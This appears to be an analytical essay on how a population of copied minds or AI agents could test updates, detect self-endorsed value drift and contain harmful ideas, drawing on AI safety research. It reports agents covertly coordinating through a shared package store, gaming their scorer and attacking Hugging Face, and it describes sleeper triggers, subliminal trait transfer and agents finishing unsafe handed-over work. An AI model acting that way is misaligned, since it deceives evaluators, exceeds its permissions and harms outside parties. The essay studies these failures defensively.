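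A full repair may take much longer than 30 days. The 2015 directive on the 787 was a stopgap that required airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, an hour's work estimated to cost $85. At that interval, an airline could miss one switch-off and still restart the counter in time. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software three years later. A clan with a short lead should therefore look for a stopgap first.

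The canaries have to be ahead in whatever causes the harm. If the harm comes from violent footage, they need to have watched more of that footage, and extra days spent on other work won't help. When an old canary fails, the clan can replace it with a copy of another canary of the same age. The copy will have that canary's memories and exposure, but a counter in the software that runs the copy may start again from zero.

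Running the canaries faster would reveal a fault sooner if the fault depends on how much they have experienced, but a counter driven by the computer's clock would still take 248 calendar days to overflow.

Testing with simulated dates takes little work. A tester in 2006 could presumably have found the Zune bug by setting a player's clock to the last day of 2008. To try every date in the next ten years, a clan could give each one to a different canary for a day. That would take about 3,650 canaries, or less than 0.4 percent of a day's work for a clan of a million. It would miss failures that depend on both the date and the job, and events that involve everyone, such as a deadline on which the whole clan files its taxes. A mind with a planted trigger might also check the news before it believed the date. Hubinger's models were easy to test because they acted on whatever year they were given.

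Staggered starts limit the damage from a fault even if nobody has predicted it. If a crew powered up the four control units a week apart, they would fail a week apart. If a clan of a million started its copies evenly over 248 days, a fault like Boeing's would hit about 4,000 a day instead of all at once, and the rest would have warning after the first day's losses. A power cut that restarted every copy would undo the staggering. Resetting every copy each morning would also synchronize them, though no copy would then run long enough to reach such a fault.

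To test for faults that depend on scale, the clan can update every copy in one partition. In the rumour example, the reproduction number inside that partition would be 2, as in a fully updated clan, so the test would reveal the danger. It would still miss a fault that needs more copies than the partition holds, such as a library that breaks down when half a million copies consult it at once.

The clan could also add stages between 10 percent and everyone. At 60 percent, the rumour's reproduction number would be 1.2, and an outbreak would affect about 31 percent of the updated copies, or roughly 190,000 in a clan of a million, compared with 800,000 at 100 percent. The outbreak would also grow much more slowly at 60 percent, giving the clan more time to respond.

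A reserve that never installs updates can't give early warning of a bad one, but if a firebreak protects it, it will still be healthy after an update ruins all the other copies. Since copying is easy, even 1,000 reserve copies could refill a clan once hardware was available. But they would share any flaw in the original template. When the 30-gigabyte Zunes froze, the 80- and 120-gigabyte models kept working, which suggests also keeping some copies of a different template in reserve.

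Because this reserve will fall out of date, the clan could keep a second one that runs a year behind everyone else. If the time faults take to appear is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 days, about 97 percent of them will appear before the second reserve installs the updates that contain them.

### The rising price of going back

Rolling a copy back to the day before an update erases about a week of its life if a fault takes a week to appear, and about eight months if the fault takes 248 days.

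A clan may choose to keep a fault that it would have removed if it had found it sooner. Suppose rollback loses a day of output for every day it erases, and the fault reduces output by 5 percent. If the clan finds the fault after a week, it needs 140 days without the fault to make up the output lost to rollback, compared with 2,000 days if it finds the fault after 100 days.

Rollback is harder still in a growing clan. If the number of copies doubles every 30 days, about 90 percent of those alive 100 days after an update didn't exist when the clan installed it. They have no pre-update state of their own to return to. The clan could only replace them with their ancestors' saved states, which would erase everything that made them separate individuals.

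The clan also needs saved states that are old enough. Keeping one for every day would use a lot of storage, but it could instead keep states that are roughly 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 256 days old. With nine states per copy, it could undo any update from the past 256 days and erase at most about twice as much time as necessary.

A state saved after the update but before the failure may look healthy but still contain the fault. Matsuoka warns that ordinary rollback can bring back a dormant instruction in an AI agent's memory. A copy restored from day 240 could fail again eight days later if its saved state included the counter.

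Some faults don't require rollback. Switching the power off reset the 787's counter, and the Zunes worked again on 1 January. A clan should therefore try to find out what triggered a fault before erasing anyone's memories.

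## Whether a changed mind can tell that it has changed

Owners noticed at once when a million Zunes froze, but an update that changes what copies value may not cause any visible breakdown. If an update makes canary copies slightly more willing to mislead customers, a canary asked whether anything is wrong will judge itself by its new standards and sincerely answer that nothing is. This is self-endorsed drift, a change of values that the changed mind approves of and so doesn't report as a fault.

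Bostrom and Shulman describe how a person could cause such a change by mistake. The person alters their motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and then doesn't want to undo the change because the new motives are "self-protective". For example, a man who makes himself care only about work may no longer miss his friends enough to want his old feelings back.

A canary copy might fail to report a change because it doesn't know about it, or because it knows and approves. Better self-knowledge would help only in the first case. A copy that likes its new values could describe them accurately and still see no reason to report the change.

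### What language models know about their own changes

Researchers can test a model's self-knowledge by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) and then asking it about the result. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave random preferences to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models learned from 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat. Each shopper gave a fixed weight to each of five features, such as ceiling height, but the examples never stated the weights.

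The researchers used the models' later choices to estimate how much weight the models gave each feature. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report those weights. The answers had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the estimated weights, where 1 would be perfect. The original models' answers to the same questions had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models weren't just guessing what most people like. Practice at describing their preferences raised the trained models' correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. *Looking Inward* (2024) similarly found that models trained to predict their own behaviour adjusted their predictions when that behaviour changed.

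But a model's behaviour can change well before the model can describe the change. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models and examined a large one at two points in its training. At the earlier point, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By the later point, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models from the same family learned to make the choices about as well but never learned to describe them accurately. A canary questioned too early might likewise honestly describe itself as it was before the change, even though its behaviour had already changed.

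Atkinson and colleagues also found a way to judge a model's self-reports without reading them. They compared the parts of the fine-tuning that mattered when the model made choices with the parts that mattered when it described those choices. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the similarity averaged 0.34 in models that described themselves accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. A clan could use this measure to decide which canaries to believe, although so far it has worked only on this one narrow task.

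Models do much worse when nobody tells them what to look for. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to have odd habits, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. When asked what was unusual about themselves, models of three sizes described the habit less than 10 percent of the time. A small add-on, trained to make models report their habits, raised this to 77.3 percent in the largest model.

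The add-on worked less well on habits that a model had before the add-on was trained. In tests of two habits, it succeeded 22 to 26 percent of the time if the habit came later and 8 to 10 percent if it was there from the start. Copies in a clan might therefore be better at describing the effects of an update than a flaw they inherited from the template. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that models represent different learned behaviours separately, so a canary that notices it has become more risk-seeking may not notice that it has also become less honest.

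Models are even worse at predicting their general conduct. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, to predict their own behaviour in nine tests. One question was how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. The average correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour was 0.04. Asking the same questions about AI agents in general raised it to 0.16 and produced less flattering answers. Blandfort and Pawar also trained some models on records of their own behaviour, but the training changed that behaviour, so the models' predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

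Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) report more encouraging results in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made most of the models more harmful in general. They then tried to repair the damage by training the models on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 models, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness rose and fell with measured harmfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

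After the repair, though, the trivia models rated themselves too favourably. On scales from 0 to 1, their measured harmfulness fell by 39 percent, from 0.71 to 0.43, while their own rating fell by 77 percent, from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because the measured score uses the worst of ten answers to each question. Still, a clan that treated a damaged canary and relied on its word that it had recovered might return it to work too soon. A clan has good reason to stop an update if a canary complains, but a canary's reassurance is weak evidence that the update is safe to release.

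### A patient who could be switched back

These experiments test whether a mind can describe a change, but not whether it would want to reverse it. Some patients with brain implants face that choice. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* recounts a Dutch case that Leentjens and colleagues reported. A 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease received deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send current into the brain. He became manic, and medication couldn't control it. While the stimulator was on, his doctors considered him unable to give informed consent.

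With the stimulator off, the patient could think clearly but was severely disabled. His doctors asked him to decide in that state, and he chose to turn it back on and live in a psychiatric hospital. In effect, the unaltered man reviewed and approved the change, although he knew he would lose his judgement. An earlier self may therefore approve a harmful change because the alternative looks worse. A clan should ask its reviewers both what they think an update does and whether they accept it.

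The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests that the man may have felt more like himself with the stimulator on and alienated with it off. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it rests on her interpretation rather than his testimony. So the case is good evidence that stimulation can take away a person's competence, but weaker evidence that it can make him endorse the result.

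*Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the treatment's psychological and ethical effects, defines people as autonomous if they identify with their own desires, unless something alienating is the main cause of that identification. By this standard, a canary's approval of its new values counts for little if the update produced that approval.

### A review by earlier selves

Bostrom and Shulman would let earlier saved states veto a change after seeing its effects, but they don't say how. A clan might do it as follows.

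Before installing the update, the clan draws 30 copies by lot and saves their states. When the observation window ends, someone starts a new copy from each saved state to serve as a reviewer. No time has passed for the reviewers, so they need a short, neutral briefing on what they have missed. The reviewers should come from members with different jobs and histories, because 30 copies of a single state would probably all vote the same way. The clan could also add a few reviewers from another template.

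Each reviewer reads 20 pairs of records showing how a canary and its unexposed twin handled similar situations, such as a customer who had paid too much. Without being told which record is the canary's, the reviewer picks the more trustworthy copy in each pair. If the update made no difference, a reviewer would prefer the unexposed twin in 15 or more pairs only about 2 percent of the time, so the clan could count that result as an objection.

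The reviewers work alone so that they can't influence one another. If a single objection could veto an update, a harmless update would have about a 47 percent chance of being rejected. Requiring three objections would cut this to about 2 percent, provided that reviewers read different records and make independent mistakes.

The clan should decide before the review whether it will let the reviewers carry on living, store them or end them after the vote, and tell them that the outcome won't affect their treatment. Otherwise they would have a conflict of interest, because a veto might lead the clan to replace the canaries with earlier states like the reviewers, while approval might leave the clan with no further use for the reviewers. The clan should also keep the original saved states, so that the next review can start with reviewers who know nothing about this one.

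### What the reviewers should hear

Records show what a canary did but not always why. A canary that has begun refusing refunds may have become greedy, or it may have discovered that many customers were lying. Reviewers who don't hear its reasons could veto a real improvement. But if they hear those reasons, the canary may persuade them, since copies of one mind may find the same arguments convincing.

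An experiment in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) shows how a changed mind's account of itself might spread the change. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which made it misbehave more widely. They then trained the original model on the changed model's answers to questions about itself. The original model also began to misbehave, slightly more often than the changed one. Training on self-descriptions from an unaltered GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. Training alters a model much more directly than a conversation would, so the experiment doesn't show that interviewing a changed mind would change the reviewer.

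A written summary would be safer, but it can hide the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes tests of a small model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. In an early test of seven aspects of behaviour, the model's score for turning down extra resources and power fell by about 18 points, but its overall score didn't change. A fall of 18 points in one of seven scores lowers their average by less than 3, which is easy to mistake for noise.

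The model's answers were also misleading when it reasoned first. When three-quarters of the medical advice in its training was harmful, its score for turning down resources and power fell by 30.4 points if it answered immediately, but by only 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, if it reasoned before answering. The reviewers should therefore see what canaries do when they can't reason first, as well as the statements they prepare.

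A clan could divide the reviewers into two groups and let only one group hear the canary's reasons. If that group approved the update and the other objected, the clan would know that the reasons were persuasive, but not whether they were good. As a test, it could then have an unexposed copy argue for a policy the clan already knows is harmful. If that copy persuaded as many reviewers as the canary did, the canary's success would be little evidence that its reasons were good.

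### Many small steps

Reviewers can judge every update carefully and still let the clan drift a long way, as in the earlier example of templates that each lost a little honesty. Suppose an alarm goes off when a new version's values differ by at least 5 units from the comparison version's, and each new version moves 4 units further in the same direction. Comparing each version with the previous one never sets off the alarm, but comparing it with the original does so at the second new version, when the difference reaches 8.

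The essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* explains why a mind might willingly accept such gradual drift. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He could give the money to charity and would still be very peaceful, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again and again. Suppose that each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5 percent more murderous but no more. The original Gandhi would stop after five pills, but the next decision belongs to the Gandhi who has taken five, and he is happy to take five more. This continues until he is killing people.

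If Gandhi foresaw all this, he might treat the first pill as a choice about the whole series and refuse it. The essay suggests a less drastic solution, committing in advance to a fixed limit. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, and after five pills he would want to move it, but the plan works because the friend has taken no pills.

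Before the first update, a clan could likewise set a limit on total change and have it enforced by minds that the updates don't alter, such as saved states of the original template. Reviewers drawn from the latest version would be unsuitable because they would resemble the Gandhi who has already taken five pills.

Comparison with the original also makes slow changes easier to measure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that two samples from the same unchanged model typically differed by about 3 points in their scores for turning down resources and power. The smallest change the test could reliably detect ranged from about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model. A change of 4 points could therefore escape notice in a comparison with the previous version, but after four such changes, the total difference of 16 points from the original would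 be easy to detect.

A fixed baseline will also set off alarms when values merely wander. If each version moves 4 units up or down at random, the alarm has about a 97 percent chance of going off within ten versions. An alarm should therefore lead to a review, not an automatic veto.

### When the past is wrong

A clan that never allowed its values to move far from the original template's could never correct a serious moral mistake. Two centuries ago, many people saw nothing wrong with beating children. Suppose a template came from someone with that view, and canaries who had worked in a school came to think hitting pupils was cruel. Reviewers from the original template might see only a loss of discipline and veto the change.

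The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that we can't properly judge some choices in advance. She imagines a chance to become a vampire. Every vampire you meet recommends it, but you can't know what it is like until you are one, and becoming one may change what you care about. Their enthusiasm might mean that the life is wonderful, or only that becoming a vampire makes people like being one. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be.

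Much like the person meeting the vampires, reviewers can study everything the canaries do and still not know what it is like to have the canaries' values. A reviewer could install the update to find out, but would then judge it with altered values. Rolling the reviewer back would restore its old values but erase its memory of the new ones.

The decision theorist Richard Pettigrew thinks people can handle such decisions by treating their future preferences as one more thing they are uncertain about. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes weighing the values of one's past, present and future selves against one another. If an update is worth −10 to a copy's present self and +6 to the self it would become, equal weights give an average of −2, and the copy should refuse. It should accept only if the future self gets more than 62.5 percent of the weight.

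This counts past selves' values without letting them block change forever. But it requires a common scale for how strongly different selves care about things, and it can be abused. An update that made copies adore the update could raise the future self's +6 to +600, which would outweigh the other selves' values under almost any weights. A clan using Pettigrew's method would have to discount approval that the update directly produced, as the definition of autonomy in *Deep Brain Stimulation* also suggests.

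The clan could also use copies to tell learning from corruption. It could start 100 copies from the original template, without the update, and show each one the evidence that changed the canaries' minds, in a different order each time. If 90 of them decided that hitting pupils was cruel, the template's own standards would support the change. If they agreed only when a charming colleague spoke last, the clan should be suspicious. Even if all 100 agreed, they could be wrong, because they might share the same flaw. The method also fails if the update changed the canaries' values directly, because there would be no evidence to show the copies.

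When the clan can't tell whether a change is an improvement, a veto could keep the update among the canaries for longer and leave the decision to a later panel. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early, especially changes that might mistakenly remove the will to reverse them.

A clan can check for that danger during the trial by asking the canaries and their unexposed twins whether they would accept a rollback if reviewers recommended one. Some copies in both groups will refuse because they have made friends or learned things they don't want to lose. But if 80 percent of the twins would accept and only 30 percent of the canaries would, the update has probably made copies less willing to go back. The clan should then keep the update from spreading, even if the reviewers can't agree on whether the canaries' new values are better.

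## Whether ideas can be kept inside a partition

A clan can keep a suspect update among its canaries by not installing it on anyone else. It has much less control over what the canaries say, and ideas can spread that way without being installed. A harmful idea can get past a firebreak in a permitted message, or through a shared system that nobody counted as a link. Copies of one mind in similar situations may also think of the same idea separately on both sides of the firebreak.

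### A message board in a software store

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them ended up on a shared message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

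The agents all fetched software packages from the same internal store, where each could see traces of what others had fetched. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages there, using only the permissions it needed to install packages. More than 50 agents joined within hours. Over five days, agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to fool the program that scored them. About 700 agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

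Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in, although they recognised it was outside their task. About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, so the population was nearly a single clan. But the 90 percent figure has no comparison group. Agents that stayed on the board may have been unusually willing to cheat, and may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. METR also used AI agents to read most of the records, and warns that these readers made mistakes.

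The package store was a hidden link of the kind that a shared library or supplier could create between partitions. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, found a similar link when they examined 14 publicly documented set-ups for testing AI agents. One set-up placed supposedly separate environments on a common network by default. The researchers put three new markers in one environment and read all three from another. When they switched off the receiving environment's network, the markers no longer got through.

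No AI model took part in that check, so it can't show whether an agent would have found the link. But a clan could run a similar test by planting a distinctive phrase in one partition and looking for it in the others. The clan should repeat the test after every change to a shared system, and also look for phrases left by copies that have since stopped running, because the files those copies wrote can remain.

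### Finishing someone else's work

Even if a clan finds every hidden link, its partitions still have to exchange some messages. Wu and colleagues at Tencent built a benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, to test what happens when one agent takes over another's unsafe work. Its 20 scenarios include refunds, medical privacy and software releases. In each, an agent can either take a specific harmful action or finish the job safely.

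The researchers tested each model with a legitimate task, with a direct request to do the harmful thing, and with the history of an agent that had accepted the harmful request and looked into the job, and was about to act. In the last case the only new instruction was "Continue". A model with weakened safeguards had written these histories. Using a protected log, the researchers counted harm only if the new agent carried out the action itself.

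| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm when asked directly | Harm after taking over unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3 did harm in four of 20 scenarios when asked to, but in 11 when it took over a colleague's half-finished work. A model's resistance to a harmful request was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would do harm when continuing work that a colleague had started.

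The researchers also cut some histories short. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in six of the 22 cases where the shortened history ended with a complete action, and in none of the 38 where it stopped partway through a sentence or a line of reasoning. A clan might therefore let partitions exchange findings but not pending decisions, and require any copy that takes over a job to get new authorisation for it.

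These results come from a single run of each scenario, so a model that did no harm in 20 normal tasks could still do harm in as many as 14 percent of such tasks. The histories were artificial, and real messages between agents might be less persuasive. Each test also ended after one handoff, and Wu and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a self-sustaining outbreak.

If 40 percent of the agents that received unsafe work adopted it, an outbreak could grow once each affected agent passed its work to more than 2.5 others on average. At 95 percent, it could grow with an average of just over one recipient. But the experiment measured harmful actions, and an agent that takes a harmful action may not pass unsafe work to others.

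### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A clan might have inspectors read every message and remove anything that mentions a harmful idea. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this may not be enough when the messages serve as training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a design in which researchers told one model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model sometimes became fond of cats too, although the training data contained no mention of them. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning.

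According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning, even after filtering. In the original study, traits mostly failed to pass between different models, which suggests that copies of one template are especially vulnerable. A go-between built from another template might therefore block a trait, but Aden-Ali and colleagues later found that ordinary language could carry a trait between models of different designs. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the receiving model may pick up a related trait instead of the original, so a clan that tested only for the original could miss the change.

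Most of this evidence concerns training rather than conversation, but *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites work in which hidden cues in prompts spread biases between agents.

Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites a July 2026 post whose title claims instead that the effect occurs at every rank (roughly, the number of weights LoRA adds) given enough data and a suitable learning rate. If LoRA is the cause, a clan could avoid the problem by training its copies another way. Until researchers settle this, it would be safer not to train copies in one partition on anything written by copies in a suspect partition, even tables of numbers.

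### The same idea on both sides

A firebreak can't stop copies in separate partitions from coming up with the same idea independently. Suppose each copy makes ten decisions a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of thinking of a particular fraud each time. A partition of 10,000 copies then makes 100,000 decisions a day, so a copy in it thinks of the fraud every ten days on average. Within 30 days, at least one copy will have thought of it in about 95 percent of such partitions. With the reproduction number of 2 used earlier, the fraud will have taken hold in about 78 percent of all partitions.

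That assumes each copy's chance of having the idea is independent of the others'. If a change in the tax rules makes the fraud obvious, copies in every partition may think of it the same afternoon.

The Hugging Face incident contains some signs of rediscovery. Agents had set up a different message board about five hours before the main one. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been improvising such boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have reportedly done the same. But Wu and colleagues point out that agents might gather on one board because they discovered it independently, started with the same information, or were connected by a channel that nobody has found. An investigator who knew only that the agents had gathered there couldn't tell which explanation was right.

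A clan could tell leaks from rediscovery by keeping some partitions completely sealed. Suppose an idea appears in a share *a* of the sealed partitions and a share *b* of otherwise similar ones that exchange messages. If leaks and rediscovery are independent, the chance that the idea arrives by a leak is

(b − a)/(1 − a).

If the idea appears in 25 percent of sealed partitions and 40 percent of linked ones, a partition that would not develop the idea on its own has a 20 percent chance of getting it through links. Cutting every link would lower the share of partitions with the idea only from 40 percent to 25 percent.

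To lower it further, the clan has to change whatever prompts the idea. The developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into in the specified way. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks, so removing such tasks would have removed a common motive. Similarly, if copies in ten partitions invent the same way of falsifying their hours, the clan should probably look at their deadlines before their messages.

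Firebreaks are still useful because they work best against failures that start rarely and spread easily. RogueHandoff-20 suggests that some harmful ideas are like this, since models that almost never did harm on their own often did so when they inherited someone else's plan.

### Whether the wiring matters

Firebreaks also work only if who talks to whom affects what a population comes to believe. Two papers from October 2026 disagree about whether this is true of populations of language models.

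In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that meet in pairs and score points if both say the same word. Once everyone had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some agents with stubborn ones that always said the other. In a network where some agents had far more contacts than others, the median share of stubborn agents needed to flip the population was 3 percent if they held the best-connected positions, 16 percent if they were placed at random and 35 percent if they held the least-connected positions.

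In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) simulated agents that told one another how likely they thought a claim was to be true, and measured what the population believed after 30 rounds. How well connected the network was explained no variation in average belief beyond what other factors explained. Which model the agents used and how they worded their messages mattered far more. With four of the eight models, populations tended to become confident of false claims.

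| | Passaro and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B, Phi-4 | Eight smaller models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters |
| Task | Agree on one of two words | Judge whether a claim is true |
| Largest simulation | 100,000 agents (10,000 in the tests with stubborn agents) | 10,000 agents |
| Main measure | Share of stubborn agents needed to flip the population | Average belief at the end |
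| Effect of the network | Large, especially for where stubborn agents sit | Almost none |

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In one, neither word is correct, so agents keep using the established word mainly because others do, and a stubborn agent with many contacts can disrupt that. In the other, a model may lean towards believing a claim, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory, whatever its neighbours think. Some of Dhayalkar's networks had a connectivity of zero, meaning that they consisted of separate pieces. If every piece drifts towards the same belief, much like rediscovery, firebreaks between them would not help.

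Dhayalkar's title claims more than his experiment tested. He varied the number of stubborn agents but not their positions. Passaro and colleagues found that position had the largest effect, but they tested no factual claims. Both papers ran their large simulations on rules extracted from the models instead of the models themselves. Dhayalkar checked his rules against real groups of 12 agents. In those groups, changing the network moved final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

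Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that whether an agent shares a post depends on both the network and the content. Their agents, all running the same small model, decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post that two of its ten contacts had shared. When the proportion was the same but the agent had 100 contacts, 20 of whom had shared the post, the chance that it would share was between 20 and 94 percent, depending on the post. The agents in the other two papers met only one other agent at a time, so those experiments couldn't have shown this effect.

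To settle the dispute, researchers could run the same models on both tasks using the same networks, including groups with thin links between them and groups with none. They should place equal numbers of stubborn agents in well-connected and poorly connected positions, then measure what the population ends up believing and how many stubborn agents it takes to change that. If moving the stubborn agents changes belief in factual claims, network structure affects more than arbitrary conventions. If unconnected groups always reach the same belief, network structure matters much less than the model.

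Researchers should also remove the stubborn agents afterwards to see whether the group recovers. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, did this with groups of 12 agents that decided whether to dismiss security alerts. They replaced the stubborn agents after 5 or 30 rounds of pushing for dismissal, and the group's average behaviour moved back towards its old level. If a population recovers like this, a firebreak can end the harm by cutting off its source, but if the change would last, as a convention might, the firebreak has to work before the change takes hold.

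Passaro and colleagues also found that restricting contact can make it easier for a minority to overturn a population's preferred word. With Phi-4, the minority had to make up a median of 29 percent of agents when everyone could talk to everyone, but only 13 percent when each agent had four contacts. With Llama, restricting contact had the opposite effect. A clan that limited conversation inside its partitions might therefore slow the spread of a bad idea but make it easier for a stubborn minority to convert the rest.

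### What quarantine costs

Some ideas a clan might want to contain are true. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that the spread, or potential spread, of true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A firebreak would probably work better against some of the kinds he distinguishes than others. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. A narrow channel can keep such details in because they are long and hard to guess. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. It can be stated in a single sentence, and another copy may well think of it independently.

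Bostrom also describes attention hazards, in which drawing attention to a known idea increases the danger. A list of forbidden topics would draw attention in this way. Among copies of one mind, even the news that partition 12 is in quarantine might point the others to the idea, since any copy could ask herself what she would have thought of doing partition 12's work.

The agents on the message board set up a small quarantine of their own. They had worked out the code that each was supposed to obtain by breaking into its target, but they thought the scorer would disqualify any agent that had seen the code too early. They called such agents "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the code. METR believes that OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the code would have worked. The mistake was fortunate here because the agents wanted to cheat. But a clan that wrongly judged a cure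 dangerous would also lose it, and the warnings would discourage anyone from discovering the error.

Containment can also make ordinary work worse. *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, a study cited by Wu and colleagues, found that defences that slow the spread of malicious instructions between agents can also impair their collaboration. A copy that has learned to distrust instructions from other agents may ignore a real warning about a faulty bridge. Wu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they cut unsafe histories short. In those 60 tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no harm but never finished the job safely. It ran out of time in 22 and left the rest unresolved.

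Another drawback of short messages is that they leave out reasons. In one of Magistrali and Shani's tests, stubborn agents made others 21 percentage points more likely to dismiss an alert when agents could see only one another's decisions. When agents could also see honest agents' reasons, that likelihood didn't rise, though stronger attacks sometimes still succeeded. A firebreak that lets through only prepared phrases would remove this protection along with the bad arguments.

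Someone has to decide which ideas are harmful, and quarantine makes that decision unusually hard to challenge. If administrators label a complaint about their own conduct as dangerous, the copies who might object can't read it. Reviewers have to read an idea to judge it, and if they come from the same template as the copies who hold it, they may be the most likely to adopt it.

A clan could give the idea to a few reviewers from another template and let them send back only a verdict. It could also publish how many messages it withholds and on what broad subjects, though even that might hint at their content. Each quarantine should end on a fixed date unless the reviewers renew it, so that administrators can't suppress an idea by doing nothing. For the genetic sequence of a virus, the clan might reasonably reverse that rule and withhold the details until reviewers agree to release them.

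## Whether a copy may be made a canary

A copy in quarantine may have done nothing wrong, and an update may ruin a canary copy that never asked to receive it. If copies have moral status, meaning their interests matter for their own sake, a clan must be able to justify such treatment to them. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) surveys the moral problems of building emulated minds. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg advises assuming that emulated people have feelings and rights, even if we doubt it.

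### Agreeing before the draw

Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. A clan can ask for consent before it copies a mind, by describing every role the copies will have, including canary, and go ahead only if the mind would accept any of them. Each copy then learns its role after it starts. Hanson expects ems who can veto copies to feel stronger ownership of their existence. He also notes that archived copies can clarify what someone knew and intended. In a dispute, the clan could therefore restart an archived copy from the time of consent and ask what it had understood.

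The mind has a good reason to agree. Suppose an update has a 1 percent chance of ruining every copy that installs it. If a clan of a million copies first tries it on 1,000 canaries drawn by lot, and the trial always reveals the flaw, each copy's risk of ruin before the draw falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

| | Everyone at once | Canaries first |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each copy before the draw | 1% | 0.001% |
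| Risk to a canary after the draw | 1% | 1% |
| Risk to any other copy after the draw | 1% | 0% |
| Copies ruined on average | 10,000 | 10 |

The prior risk falls a thousandfold because a copy is harmed only if the update is bad and that copy is chosen by lot to test it. But if the trial misses one bad update in five, the prior risk is about 0.2 percent, only a fivefold reduction. A clan that quoted the thousandfold reduction when asking for consent would mislead its members.

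It is less clear whose risk this is. If the million copies already exist, each of them risks being chosen as a canary. But a mind that is about to become a million copies knows that 1,000 of them will be canaries, and those 1,000 can't consent because they don't exist yet. The clan could therefore ask for consent again once the copies are running but before any of them has learned its role. Each would then be a separate individual with a 0.1 percent chance of being a canary, and the clan could leave out any who refused.

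### After the draw

A canary chosen by lot can object that it now bears a 1 percent risk so that 999,000 others bear none. But staging has not left it worse off than a general release would have, since it would have faced the same 1 percent risk then. It can still argue that the clan should have done without the update.

Contractualists face a similar problem. Following T. M. Scanlon, they hold that an act is right only if we can justify it to each individual, and they don't let many small benefits add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. But they disagree about whether to judge a risky act by what each person could expect beforehand (the ex ante view) or by the losses some people will end up with (the ex post view).

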